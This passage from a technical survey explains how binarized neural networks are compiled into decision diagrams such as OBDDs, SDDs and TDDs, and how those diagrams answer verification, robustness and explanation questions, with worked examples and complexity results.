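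This bound only partly explains the finding that width matters more than depth. It limits the size of the final diagram, but in the small regions measured, width mainly affects the time needed to build it. In those regions, the number of partial inputs within the radius limits the diagram's size much more tightly than the number of possible counts does. The construction must still introduce a variable for each hidden neuron and conjoin its constraint with the others, so a wide layer can be slow to compile even if the final diagram is no larger.

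The bound can also be far too high, because neurons with the same weights have the same count. In the running example, w is 2, so the bound is 1, 2, 4 and 8 nodes on the four levels. But h₁ and h₂ have the same count, and the diagram has only 1, 2, 3 and 2 nodes.

Parity, which is true when an odd number of inputs are 1, is a more extreme case. A BNN can compute parity of n inputs with n hidden neurons, whose weights are all +1 and whose thresholds run from 1 to n, and an output neuron whose weights alternate between +1 and −1. The bound is useless for such a wide layer, but the OBDD needs at most two nodes per level, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. So the size depends less on the number of neurons than on how many different weight patterns they have.

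### Some networks have no small diagram

A better algorithm cannot make every BNN compile to a small diagram. This follows from results that de Colnet and Marquis, in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes* (2023), proved or collected. Some CNF formulas have no small DNNF, and any CNF formula can be turned into a BNN with only polynomial growth. The conversion first turns the formula into a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the class:

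1. **Turn the formula into a forest.** Each clause becomes a small tree that tests the clause's literals one by one and votes +1 if any of them is true and −1 otherwise. If there are m clauses, we can add m − 1 trees that always vote −1. The total is then 1 if all clauses are true and at most −1 if any is false, so the forest accepts exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula.
2. **Turn the trees into neurons.** A node that tests x, with subtrees B₀ and B₁, computes "x is false and B₀ is true, or x is true and B₁ is true". This takes three neurons, two for the ANDs and one for the OR, all with weights of +1 or −1. A final neuron adds up the votes.
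3. **Arrange the neurons in layers.** If a connection skips a layer, a neuron that simply copies its input carries the value across.
4. **Connect each layer fully to the next.** A BNN has no weights of 0, so a neuron cannot simply ignore an input. De Colnet and Marquis therefore duplicate every hidden neuron. To ignore a value, the next neuron gives its two copies opposite weights, and they cancel out. To use the value, it gives both copies the same weight and doubles its threshold.
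5. **Connect the inputs.** The input features cannot be duplicated, so this step inserts an extra layer that reads all of them.

The last step makes each neuron ignore the inputs it doesn't need. Suppose a neuron should fire when S ≥ θ, where S is the weighted sum of the inputs it needs, and let U be the sum of the inputs it should ignore. For every whole number h from −n to n, the new layer contains two neurons, one testing S + U ≥ θ + h and the other S − U ≥ θ − h. If both fire for some h, adding the inequalities gives 2S ≥ 2θ, so the original neuron should fire too. Conversely, if S ≥ θ, both fire when h = U, and at least one fires for every other h. The original neuron can therefore be replaced by one that checks whether the new outputs sum to at least 2. This takes at most 4n + 2 new neurons for each original one.

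For example, we can compute "x₁ or x₂" with a BNN that also has to read x₃. Here, U is always −1 or +1, so two values of h are enough, and the hidden layer has four neurons:

- at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true;
- at least one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is true;
- at least two of x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃ are true;
- at least one of x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃ is true.

The output neuron fires when at least three of these conditions hold. Three or four hold if x₁ or x₂ is true, regardless of x₃, and only one holds if both are false. No single BNN neuron with three inputs can compute x₁ ∨ x₂, because that function is true on six of the eight inputs.

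The proof also needs a family of CNF formulas whose smallest DNNFs are exponentially large. De Colnet and Marquis take it from a 2014 paper by Simone Bova and colleagues, who built such formulas from expander graphs, which are sparse but highly connected. The corresponding BNNs compute the same functions, so they have no small DNNFs either. Any OBDD, SDD or d-DNNF can be written as a DNNF of about the same size, so these networks have no small OBDDs, SDDs or d-DNNFs. The result does not depend on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP, and it holds for every variable order and every vtree.

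The upper bound implies that a BNN's smallest OBDD can be exponentially large only if nʷ⁺¹ is too, which requires at least on the order of n/log n neurons in the first hidden layer. A family of BNNs with a fixed number of first-layer neurons therefore can't require exponentially large OBDDs, however many other layers it has.

De Colnet and Marquis also prove that any step-activation network can be turned into an equivalent BNN in polynomial time. A single BNN neuron always has a small diagram, while a neuron with real-valued weights may not, but this advantage disappears once neurons are combined. They warn that the conversion may be impractical because it can make the network much deeper.

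These worst-case results concern specially constructed networks. They rule out a compiler that always produces small diagrams, but they do not show that networks trained on digits need large ones. The timeouts in the experiments are evidence that compiling digit networks for all inputs is difficult with current methods, but they don't prove that the smallest diagrams for those networks are huge.

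### Why local filters help

Shi and colleagues obtained compact SDDs that cover all 2²⁵⁶ inputs of their convolutional networks for USPS digits. The SDDs are compact in large part because each convolution neuron reads only a small patch and the output neuron has only nine inputs.

Suppose these nine inputs came from nine separate parts of the image. A diagram could then read the parts one after another. After each part, it would only have to store whether the corresponding neuron fired, not the individual pixels. Even before the last part, it would have to distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Within a part, it would also have to track the partial results of a few neurons, but these depend on only a few pixels.

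Neighboring patches actually overlap slightly, as in the nearly identical network that Tang and colleagues used. The diagram must therefore store some information about the shared pixels until it has processed both patches. This overlap enlarges the diagram, but far less than connecting every neuron to the whole image would. In a fully connected BNN, every neuron in the first hidden layer depends on the last pixel, so a diagram may have to track all the counts until nearly the end.

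The experiments with 64 inputs are consistent with this explanation. Shih's learning method compiled a convolutional network for all 2⁶⁴ input combinations, but the much faster method of Zhang and colleagues could not do this for a fully connected network with ten hidden neurons. The comparison is not entirely fair because the convolutional network had two classes and the fully connected one had ten.

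### Variable order

The order of the variables can make an exponential difference to the size of an OBDD. Capelli and colleagues use the example of the multiplexer, a function that takes k address bits and 2ᵏ data bits and returns the data bit at the given address. With six address bits, there are 64 data bits. An OBDD that reads the address first needs 63 nodes to find the right data bit and 64 nodes to test it, or 127 in total. An OBDD that reads the data first needs 2⁶⁴ nodes just after reading the data, one for each combination of data bits, because the address could still point to any bit.

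Finding the best variable order is NP-hard in general. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues always read the pixels row by row from left to right, as Shih had done, so a different order might give smaller diagrams than the ones they report. No order can help with the networks built from the hard CNF formulas, but that result doesn't show how much a better order could help with trained networks.

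Reading pixels row by row suits a convolutional network poorly, because the diagram starts on all the patches along the top of the image before it finishes any of them. A patch-by-patch order finishes some neurons earlier. A vtree can follow the patches even more closely by grouping the pixels of each patch and then combining neighboring patches.

### OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs

Every OBDD can be written as an SDD, and every SDD as a d-DNNF, so the more general forms are never much larger. Sometimes they are much smaller. The hidden weighted bit function, for example, has much smaller SDDs and d-DNNFs than OBDDs. It counts the 1s among its n inputs and returns the input at that position, or 0 if there are no 1s. For 0110, the count is 2 and the second input is 1, so the function returns 1.

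An OBDD for this function is exponentially large under any variable order. Which input the count selects remains undetermined until most of the inputs have been read, so the OBDD needs separate nodes for too many combinations of the values already read. A d-DNNF can avoid this by treating each possible count s as a separate case. Its top gate is an OR over the conditions "exactly s inputs are 1, and input s is 1", each of which has a small OBDD. At most one of these conditions can hold at a time, so the OR is deterministic. Capelli and colleagues note that Bova also found an SDD of size O(n³).

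Neurons with step activations can test whether exactly s inputs are 1, so a step-activation network of polynomial size can compute this function. The conversion of de Colnet and Marquis turns that network into a BNN that is also of polynomial size. So for some BNNs, the smallest SDD is exponentially smaller than the smallest OBDD. The experiments above used only OBDDs, so they don't show whether this happens for trained BNNs.

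However, the reduced SDD for a given vtree can be exponentially larger than the smallest SDD. Van den Broeck and Darwiche showed that a single conjunction can cause this blow-up. Capelli and colleagues introduced tree decision diagrams (TDDs) to avoid this problem while still branching on groups of variables.

A TDD also follows a vtree. For each group of variables in the vtree, it has several nodes, and every setting of the group belongs to at most one of them. A node for a larger group lists pairs of nodes, one from each of the two smaller groups, and no pair may appear in more than one list. If we split the running example's variables into {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, each half needs three nodes, for zero, one and two 1s. The top node lists the three pairs whose counts add to two: (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0).

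An OBDD is a TDD whose vtree splits off one variable at a time. As with OBDDs, a function has exactly one smallest TDD for a given vtree, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time from any larger one. In this smallest TDD, the number of nodes for a group of variables equals the number of different functions, other than the constant 0, that remain after setting those variables. Conjoining two minimal TDDs and reducing the result takes polynomial time and avoids the sudden growth that can affect reduced SDDs.

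Any CNF formula of treewidth k has a TDD with at most 2ᵏ nodes per group. One can use this construction to show that some formulas with n variables have TDDs of polynomial size but need OBDDs of size at least n^(c·log n), for some constant c. Whether the gap can be exponential is still open. Any TDD can be converted into an SDD whose size is at most quadratic in the TDD's size, though the SDD may use a different vtree. SDDs are more compact for some functions, such as the hidden weighted bit function, which needs an exponentially large TDD.

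The counting argument for narrow BNNs also works for TDDs. A group of i inputs affects the rest of the network only through w counts, so it needs at most (i + 1)ʷ nodes. TDDs look promising for convolutional networks too, because their vtrees can follow the patches and their conjunctions are predictable. But Capelli and colleagues had not yet implemented a compiler, so there are no measurements for neural networks or anything else.

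### More than one bit per weight

Many practical networks use weights of four or eight bits instead of one. In *QVIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider decision diagrams hard to extend to such networks because the space of possible values is too large.

In a BNN, a neuron can have at most 33 different counts after 32 inputs. If its weights are instead four-bit integers from −8 to 7, its partial sum can take up to 32 × 8 + 1 = 257 values. For five neurons, the number of possible combinations rises from 39 million to about 1.1 trillion. The 32 inputs have only 4.3 billion settings, so the bound no longer guarantees any merging halfway through a 64-input network with only five hidden neurons.

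The inputs and activations usually have several bits too. With eight bits per pixel, a 28 × 28 image needs 6,272 Boolean variables instead of 784. A hidden neuron with a four-bit output needs four Boolean functions instead of one, and the next layer has to add up numbers instead of counting true literals.

Zhang and colleagues therefore did not compile these networks. They translated each robustness question into integer linear constraints and used a standard optimization solver. The number of constraints is at most about four times the number of neurons. The method could handle networks with 784 inputs and weights of up to ten bits, but the solver only determines whether an adversarial input exists in a given region, and it must start over for each new question.

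## What verification questions can a compiled network answer?

Some verification questions are harder than others to answer directly from the network. Questions about whether an input with a certain property exists are in NP. Questions about whether a rule holds for every input, such as whether changing a certain pixel never changes the label, are in coNP, the class of problems where a single counterexample proves the answer is no. Counting questions are harder still, and are #P-complete if they are as hard as counting the solutions of any Boolean formula.

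On a reduced OBDD, most of these questions take little time relative to the size of the diagram:

| Question | Procedure on the OBDD | Time on the OBDD | Complexity for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any input in a region get the wrong label? | conjoin with the region's diagram and see if anything remains | product of the two sizes | NP-complete |
| Does the output ignore a feature? | look for a node that tests it | linear | coNP-complete |
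| Does a feature act in one direction only? | compare the function with the feature on and off | quadratic | coNP-complete |
| Do two networks agree on every input? | compare the two root nodes | constant | coNP-complete |
| Can k flips change one input's label? | find a shortest path | linear | NP-complete |
| How many inputs belong to a class? | add up counts from the leaves | linear | #P-complete |
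| How likely is a class, given some feature values? | fix the values, then count | linear | #P-complete |
| How many flips does it take on average? | shrink each class repeatedly | possibly exponential | PP-hard |

These times do not include compilation, and linear time can still be long when a diagram has 150 million nodes.

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proves that nine such questions are NP-hard for BNNs but tractable for decision trees. The proof for ignored features conjoins an arbitrary CNF formula with a new variable x. The result depends on x exactly when the formula is satisfiable, because an unsatisfiable formula makes the result always 0. Since any CNF formula can be turned into a BNN of polynomial size, a fast test for ignored features would also solve SAT quickly.

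*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) found the same gap between decision diagrams and networks with ReLU activations, which output max(0, z) instead of a single bit. Finding the smallest change that flips a label is NP-hard even for networks with a few layers. Counting accepted inputs is hard even if the answer only has to be within a small percentage of the true number.

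### Rules that must hold for every input

Under many rules, no input with certain feature values may receive a certain label. To check such a rule, we fix those values in the diagram and see whether any path still leads to the forbidden label. In the running example, setting x₁, x₂ and x₃ to 1 leads from A through B1 and C2 to leaf 0, so the network accepts no input that starts with three 1s.

Checking for ignored features is even easier. If the output does not depend on a feature, both edges of any node testing that feature would lead to the same place, and reduction removes such nodes. Scanning the reduced OBDD for the feature's name is therefore enough, as Shih notes. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that the remaining features form the only minimal set that determines the output on every input. They also prove that finding ignored features is coNP-complete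 even for a single neuron with real-valued weights. A BNN neuron depends on all its inputs unless it is constant, but a network of such neurons can ignore a feature. The BNN for "x₁ or x₂" in the previous section ignores x₃, although all four of its hidden neurons take x₃ as an input.

A bank might also require that a higher income never turn an approved loan into a rejected one. A function is monotone in a feature if turning that feature on never changes the output from 1 to 0. It is unate in the feature if turning the feature on can change the output in at most one direction. To test for monotonicity, we check whether the function with the feature off implies the function with the feature on.

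For x₁ in the running example, these two functions are the sub-diagrams at B0 and B1. B0 accepts if exactly two of the other inputs are 1, and B1 accepts if exactly one is. Neither implies the other, so the network is not unate in x₁. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1 at 0100, but from 1 to 0 at 0110. A single BNN neuron is always unate because each input can only change the output in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The running example lacks this property because h₁ and h₂ affect the output in opposite directions.

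Two networks agree on every input exactly when their reduced OBDDs under the same variable order are identical. If the software stores both diagrams in one shared table, it only has to check whether they have the same root. If the networks disagree, we can build a diagram of the inputs on which they differ and count those inputs. For example, the network in the running example and its neuron h₁ disagree on the five inputs with at least three 1s.

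### Probabilities and maps of the pixels

If every input is equally likely, a model count divided by the number of possible inputs is a probability. In the running example, fixing x₁ = 1 leads to node B1, which accepts three of its eight completions. The probability of class 1 given x₁ = 1 is therefore 3/8.

We can also ask how often a feature is on within a class. In *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020), this share is the model count with the feature on divided by the total model count for the class. For x₁ and class 1, it is 3/6. A share of 1 means every member of the class has the feature, and a share of 0 means none does. Either result may surprise someone who knows what the class should contain.

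After the upward pass, one more pass down the diagram is enough to compute this share for every feature. The upward pass counted the completions each node accepts, and the downward pass counts the partial inputs that reach each node. For x₃, one partial input reaches C0, two reach C1 and one reaches C2. Their 1-edges lead to 1, 1 and 0 accepted completions, so x₃ is on in 1·1 + 2·1 + 1·0 = 3 of the six accepted inputs.

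Darwiche points out that compilation also lets us ask such questions about individual neurons. In the running example, 11 inputs make h₁ fire, and 7 of them have x₁ = 1.

Shi and colleagues used these methods to draw two maps of a convolutional network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. The network classified 98.74% of the test images correctly, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes. The first map, the marginal grid, shows the probability that each pixel is white if the network labels the image a one. Pixels in the middle were somewhat more likely to be white, as one would expect. They had to rescale the colors to make this pattern clear, presumably because most of the probabilities were close to one half.

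The second map, the unateness grid, shows the direction in which each pixel can change the label. Most pixels could change it in only one direction, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the network's overall behavior is fairly simple.

The network also ignored many pixels along the right and bottom edges because of its design. Its 3 × 3 filters move two pixels at a time and produce a 7 × 7 grid. The 2 × 2 filters of the next layer also move two steps at a time, so they never reach the last row or column of that grid. The output can therefore depend on at most the upper left 13 × 13 pixels, or 169 of the 256. Another block of ignored pixels, closer to the middle, fed into only one second-layer neuron, and the compiled output neuron did not depend on that neuron.

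### The distance from one input to the other class

The robustness of an input is the smallest number of features we have to flip to change its label, which is the Hamming distance to the nearest input of the other class. If the network gives every input the same label, robustness is infinite.

On an OBDD, this is a shortest-path problem. Following the edge that matches the input's value costs nothing, and following the other edge costs one flip. For a node whose matching edge leads to c and whose other edge leads to c′, the distance is

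d = min(d(c), 1 + d(c′)).

The distance is 0 at the leaf for the other class and infinite at the leaf for the input's own class. Skipped variables cost nothing because they can keep their values. Here is the calculation for 0000, which the running network rejects:

| Node | Cost through the 0-edge | Cost through the 1-edge | Distance to leaf 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | ∞ | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| D2 | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
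| C0 | ∞ | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| C1 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| B0 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |

So 0000 has robustness 2. Each node needs only one calculation, so the running time is linear in the size of the diagram. Barceló and colleagues show that the same method works even if different paths test the variables in different orders. We can also recover the flips themselves by recording which edge gave the minimum at each node. Such minimal changes can explain a decision, and Darwiche calls these explanations necessary reasons.

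If the diagram covers only the inputs within distance r of the example, the method still finds the exact robustness when the robustness is at most r. Otherwise, we learn only that the robustness is greater than r.

Without a compiled diagram, we can use a SAT solver to check whether k flips are enough, and find the smallest such k by binary search. For 256 features, this takes at most nine solver calls, but each call could be slow.

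Replacing the minimum with a maximum and adding one flip for each skipped variable gives the distance to the farthest member of a class. The accepted input farthest from 1100 is 0011, at distance 4. Audemard and colleagues suggested in 2020 that if a class contains inputs very far from a typical example, the training data may have been biased.

### Average robustness over all inputs

Computing the robustness of each of 2²⁵⁶ images separately is impossible. Shi and colleagues instead compute the average by handling many inputs at once:

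1. Start with the set H₁ of all inputs that the network accepts.
2. Form H₂ by keeping only the inputs in H₁ whose neighbors, the inputs one flip away, are all in H₁ too. Form H₃ from H₂ in the same way, and continue until no inputs are left.
3. Count the inputs that are in Hₖ but not in Hₖ₊₁. These have robustness exactly k.
4. Repeat the procedure for the rejected inputs, add up all the robustness values and divide by the number of possible inputs.

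The method works because an input is in Hₖ exactly when all inputs within k − 1 flips have the same label. To form the next set, we fix a feature to 1 in the current diagram, fix it to 0 in a copy, and conjoin the two. An input satisfies both if it stays in the set whichever value the feature has. We do this for every feature and conjoin the results.

In the running example, the procedure gives these numbers:

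| Set | Accepted inputs left | Rejected inputs left |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 6 | 10 |
| H₂ | 0 | 2 |
| H₃ | – | 0 |

Every accepted input has two 1s, so all its neighbors are rejected. Rejected inputs with one or three 1s have accepted neighbors, while the other two, 0000 and 1111, are two bit flips from the nearest accepted input. Fourteen inputs therefore have robustness 1 and two have robustness 2, so the average is (14·1 + 2·2)/16 = 1.125.

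We can also add up the sizes of the sets, since an input with robustness k appears in exactly k of them. This gives 6 + 10 + 2 = 18, and 18/16 is again 1.125.

Each step is a standard SDD operation. But with 256 features, forming each new set takes 511 conjunctions, and the size bounds multiply, as they do when neurons are combined. The total time can therefore be exponential even if the network's SDD is small.

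The source of this growth is easier to see with an OBDD. To decide whether an input is in H₂, a diagram has to track the node the input reaches in the original OBDD and the nodes its neighbors reach. There may be exponentially many combinations of these nodes, but there are few in the running example because flipping one bit of the input changes the number of 1s by only one.

Shi and colleagues also prove that the problem is PP-hard when the function is given as a CNF formula. If we conjoin a formula on n variables with a new variable, every satisfying input has robustness 1, because setting the new variable to false makes the conjunction false. The total robustness of the satisfying inputs divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹ is therefore the original formula's model count divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹, so computing it is at least as hard as counting models. This result does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for compiled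 functions.

### Two networks with different seeds

Shi and colleagues applied the algorithm to two convolutional networks that distinguish handwritten ones from twos in 16 × 16 images. The networks had the same architecture and training data and differed only in the random seed for their initial parameters.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
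| SDD size (total branches) | 3,653 | 440 |
| Average robustness, all images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Maximum robustness | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The networks' accuracies differ by only 1.25 percentage points, but the first network is more than three times as robust on average over all possible images. Shi and colleagues conclude that the more robust of two similarly accurate networks is preferable because it should better withstand noise and adversarial changes.

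They also looked for the test images that the second network classified most and least robustly. Flipping a single pixel was enough to change the label of one image of a 1 and one image of a 2. They suggest that training images with very low robustness may be anomalies in the data or point to weaknesses in the classifier.

The experiment shows that networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness, but two training runs are too few to show how common such differences are. On the test images, the first network's advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.7.

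### What an average over all images measures

Shi and colleagues' definition averages over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images with equal weight. Almost all of these images look like random noise, so the average mainly measures how many pixels of a noise image must change before its label changes.

A network can also have a high average robustness because it gives nearly all inputs the same label. For example, a network that accepts only 1111 gives the other 15 of the 16 inputs the same label. Its average robustness is 33/16, or about 2.06, almost twice the running example's 1.125.

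The first digit network must be lopsided in this way. A theorem that Harper proved in 1966 implies that no function that accepts half of all inputs has a higher average robustness than a majority vote. With 256 pixels, the majority vote's average is about 6.9. The network can average 11.77 only if it gives the same label to more than 90% of all possible images. Yet the test set contains both digits, and the network classifies 98% of it correctly, so we can infer little from its behavior on noise about how it divides real digits.

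The average over test images is more relevant and easier to compute. Tang and colleagues define it separately as sample-based robustness and note that practical evaluations commonly use sample data. It requires only one shortest-path calculation per image, not the computationally demanding algorithm for all inputs. But it covers only the images in the sample, and it includes misclassified images, for which a large distance to the other class is not an advantage.

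We can also keep all inputs but weight them by how likely they are. If the features are independent, only the counting step changes. At each node, we multiply the result from each edge by the probability of that feature value and add the two products. Suppose each feature in the running example is 1 with probability 0.9. D1 then has the value 0.9 and D2 has 0.1, so C1 has 0.1·0.9 + 0.9·0.1 = 0.18. At the root, the probability of acceptance is 0.0486, compared with 0.375 when all inputs are equally likely.

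We can weight the average robustness in the same way. The inputs 0000 and 1111 have robustness 2 and a combined probability of 0.6562. All other inputs have robustness 1, so weighting raises the average from 1.125 to about 1.66.

Independent pixels are still unrealistic, because neighboring pixels in an image of a digit tend to have the same color. If each pixel's probability depends on the previous pixel in the variable order, we can keep two values per node, one for each color of the previous pixel. This at most doubles the work, once we have added nodes for any skipped variables. For more realistic distributions, the program has to track more pixels, and each one can double the work. Weighting does not make the average-robustness algorithm faster, because the program still has to build the sets H₁, H₂ and so on, which are the same for every distribution.

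## How does a compiled network explain a single decision?

An input's robustness is the smallest number of features that must change to change the decision. To explain the decision, we also need to know which feature values it depends on, and we can find these exactly with a compiled network. For one 256-pixel image of a handwritten zero, Shi and colleagues found that three white pixels were enough to determine the label, regardless of the other pixels.

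### Sufficient, necessary and complete reasons

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of the input's feature values that fixes the decision, whatever values the other features have. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* introduced the idea in 2018 under the name PI-explanation. PI stands for prime implicant, the logical term for a minimal set of literals that guarantees a formula is true.

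A necessary reason, or contrastive explanation, is a minimal set of the input's feature values such that changing all of them changes the decision. The number of values in the smallest necessary reason equals the input's robustness.

In the running example, which accepts inputs with exactly two 1s, three inputs have these reasons:

| Input | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
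| 1100 | accept | all four values together | each of the four values alone |
| 0000 | reject | any three zeros | any two zeros |
| 1110 | reject | the three 1s together | each of the three 1s alone |

Changing any single value of 1100 changes the decision, so its only sufficient reason includes all four values. For 0000, any three zeros are a sufficient reason because they allow at most one 1. Two zeros are not enough because the other two inputs could both be 1, which would change the decision. For 1110, x₄ doesn't matter because the network also rejects 1111.

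A sufficient reason shares at least one value with every necessary reason. Otherwise we could change the decision without changing any of the values that guarantee it. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that contain a value from every necessary reason, and the necessary reasons are exactly the minimal sets that contain a value from every sufficient reason. So if an image has five sufficient reasons, no two of which share a pixel, at least five pixels must flip before its label changes.

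The complete reason combines all of these into one formula. Darwiche and Hirth introduced it in 2020. In his 2023 tutorial, Darwiche defines it as the weakest formula that implies the class formula and uses only the input's own feature values, joined by ANDs and ORs. "Weakest" means true on as many inputs as possible. Without the restriction to the input's own values, the weakest formula would be the class formula itself, which is the same for every input in the class.

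The complete reason for the decision on 0000 is "at least three of the four inputs are 0". This formula is true for 0000 and for the four input combinations with a single 1. The network also rejects the five combinations with three or four 1s, but for a different reason. The sufficient reasons are the minimal sets of values that make the complete reason true, and the necessary reasons are the minimal sets of values that make it false when flipped.

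### Finding one sufficient reason

To find a sufficient reason, we can start with all of the input's values and try to drop them one at a time. If the remaining values still fix the decision, we leave the feature out. If not, we put it back. For 0000, this gives:

| Feature to drop | Values still fixed | Can the network accept? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂ = x₃ = x₄ = 0 | no | drop |
| x₂ | x₃ = x₄ = 0 | yes, 1100 | keep |
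| x₃ | x₂ = x₄ = 0 | yes, 1010 | keep |
| x₄ | x₂ = x₃ = 0 | yes, 1001 | keep |

The result is x₂ = x₃ = x₄ = 0. If we tried the features in the opposite order, we would drop x₄ instead of x₁.

To test whether we can drop a feature, we fix the values of the remaining features in the OBDD and check whether any path still leads to the leaf for the other class. One pass over the features is enough, because if we can't drop a feature now, dropping others won't change that. For n features, we run n tests, each taking time linear in the size of the diagram.

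*Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) proves that the method takes polynomial time on any form that allows three operations in polynomial time: fixing features, checking whether the result is ever true, and checking whether it is always true. OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs qualify. Earlier methods compiled an OBDD into a second OBDD that represented all the sufficient reasons. This compilation could take exponential time, even if the user wanted only one reason.

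The same loop finds a necessary reason if we reverse the test. We start with all features free and fix them one at a time, as long as some setting of the remaining free features still changes the decision. For the input 0000, we can fix x₁ and x₂, which leaves the necessary reason x₃ = x₄ = 0.

For a network with ten classes, we can use one diagram per class, as BDD4BNN does. A set of input values guarantees the label 4 if none of the other nine diagrams can be true when those values are fixed. Darwiche also describes how to explain why an image is labeled 4 and not 9. We merge all classes except 9 into one and look for the necessary reasons for that merged class. Each necessary reason then gives a minimal change that turns the label into a 9 rather than some other digit.

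### Smallest reasons and complete lists

A minimal reason isn't always a smallest one. Audemard and colleagues give the example of a small BNN that recognizes hollyhocks by four features. It accepts a flower if x₁ is 1 and either x₂ is 1 or both x₃ and x₄ are. For the input 1111, trying to drop the features in order from x₁ to x₄ gives the reason x₁ = x₃ = x₄ = 1. The opposite order gives the shorter reason x₁ = x₂ = 1.

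Finding a shortest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, which are a special case of d-DNNFs, according to Darwiche's survey of complexity results. By contrast, the shortest-path method for robustness also finds a smallest necessary reason on an OBDD in linear time.

A decision can also have far too many sufficient reasons to list. Suppose a BNN neuron with 784 inputs has threshold 392, and all of its literals are true on some image. Any 392 of the pixels then form a sufficient reason, so there are more than 10²³⁴ of them, although the neuron's diagram has only 154,056 nodes. No decision on 784 features can have more sufficient reasons, because none contains another and Sperner's theorem (1928) therefore limits their number to the number of ways to choose half of the features.

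Huang and colleagues therefore list explanations one at a time. Their algorithm uses a SAT solver to propose a set of features to fix:

1. If fixing these features fixes the decision, the algorithm shrinks the set to a sufficient reason.
2. If not, changing some of the other features can change the decision, so the algorithm shrinks the set of other features to a necessary reason.
3. It adds a clause that keeps the solver from proposing any set that would lead to the same reason again.

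The list is complete when the solver finds no further set. Each explanation takes one solver call. The formula has one variable per feature and doesn't include the network, but its number of clauses grows with the list.

In experiments on eleven datasets, listing all explanations for an input took less than 0.2 seconds with d-DNNFs and at most 0.016 seconds with SDDs. An advantage of SDDs is that checking whether a reduced SDD is always true or always false takes constant time, because such an SDD is a single node. No input had more than 36 sufficient reasons. But the classifiers were decision trees, and the largest d-DNNF had only 484 nodes, so we can infer little about BNNs from these experiments.

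In *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023), de Colnet and Marquis prove that we can list all prime implicants of a decision-DNNF in time polynomial in the circuit's size and the length of the list. A decision-DNNF is a DNNF in which each OR gate branches on a single variable, as an OBDD node does. The list covers every input in the class, not just the one we want to explain. In the running example, the rejecting class has eight prime implicants (any three 0s or any three 1s), and only four of them apply to 0000. For larger functions, nearly all of the list could be irrelevant to the input we want to explain. De Colnet and Marquis also give evidence that listing only the sufficient reasons for one input is harder.

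### Explaining a BNN without compiling it

The loop for finding a sufficient reason also works on the network itself, with a SAT solver doing each test. A 784-pixel image then needs 784 solver calls, any of which could be slow. Audemard and colleagues proved that finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard for BNNs, so there is probably no algorithm that is always fast.

Their proof starts from any CNF formula and adds a new variable and a clause requiring at least one variable to be 0. The extended formula is false when all variables are 1, so a classifier that computes it rejects that input. If the original formula is unsatisfiable, the classifier rejects every input, and the only sufficient reason for the decision is the empty set. If the original formula is satisfiable, the classifier accepts any satisfying input with the new variable set to 0, so the empty set isn't sufficient.

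Since a BNN of polynomial size can compute the extended formula, a fast method for finding sufficient reasons would also solve SAT quickly.

### Why explanation needs less than counting

Counting requires a circuit that is both decomposable and deterministic, but explaining a decision does not require determinism. The way we compute the complete reason shows this most clearly.

An OBDD node that tests x has a sub-diagram α on its 0-edge and a sub-diagram β on its 1-edge. As a circuit, the node is (¬x ∧ α) ∨ (x ∧ β), or equivalently (x ∨ α) ∧ (¬x ∨ β), since both reduce to α when x is 0 and to β when x is 1. In the second form, the inputs of an OR gate never share a variable, because α and β don't test x again. Darwiche calls such circuits OR-decomposable.

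Given an OR-decomposable circuit for the input's class, we get the complete reason by replacing every literal that is false on the input with the constant "false". This takes linear time. To explain why the running example rejects 0000, we treat leaf 0 as true and leaf 1 as false. All features are 0, so each node becomes α ∧ (¬x ∨ β):

| Node | Formula after replacement |
|---|---|
| D1 | x₄ is 0 |
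| D2 | false |
| C0 | x₃ or x₄ is 0 |
| C1 | x₃ and x₄ are both 0 |
| C2 | false |
| B0 | at least two of x₂, x₃ and x₄ are 0 |
| B1 | x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 0 |
| A | at least three of the four inputs are 0 |

The method can fail if the inputs of an OR gate share variables. For example, (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂) is equivalent to x₂, so x₂ = 1 is a sufficient reason for accepting the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1. But replacing ¬x₁ with "false" leaves x₁ ∧ x₂, which wrongly includes x₁ = 1 in the reason.

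The complete reason also simplifies the drop-one-feature loop. It contains only literals that are true on the input, so changing features can only turn it from true to false. The worst case for a set of fixed values is that all other features change, so we can test the set by flipping those features and evaluating the formula once.

A CNF formula is OR-decomposable if no clause repeats a variable. The eight clauses for the running example require any three inputs to include both a 1 and a 0. For the accepted input 1100, we delete the literals x₃, x₄, ¬x₁ and ¬x₂, and the remaining clauses reduce to x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄. This takes linear time on any CNF formula, although counting the formula's satisfying inputs is #P-complete.

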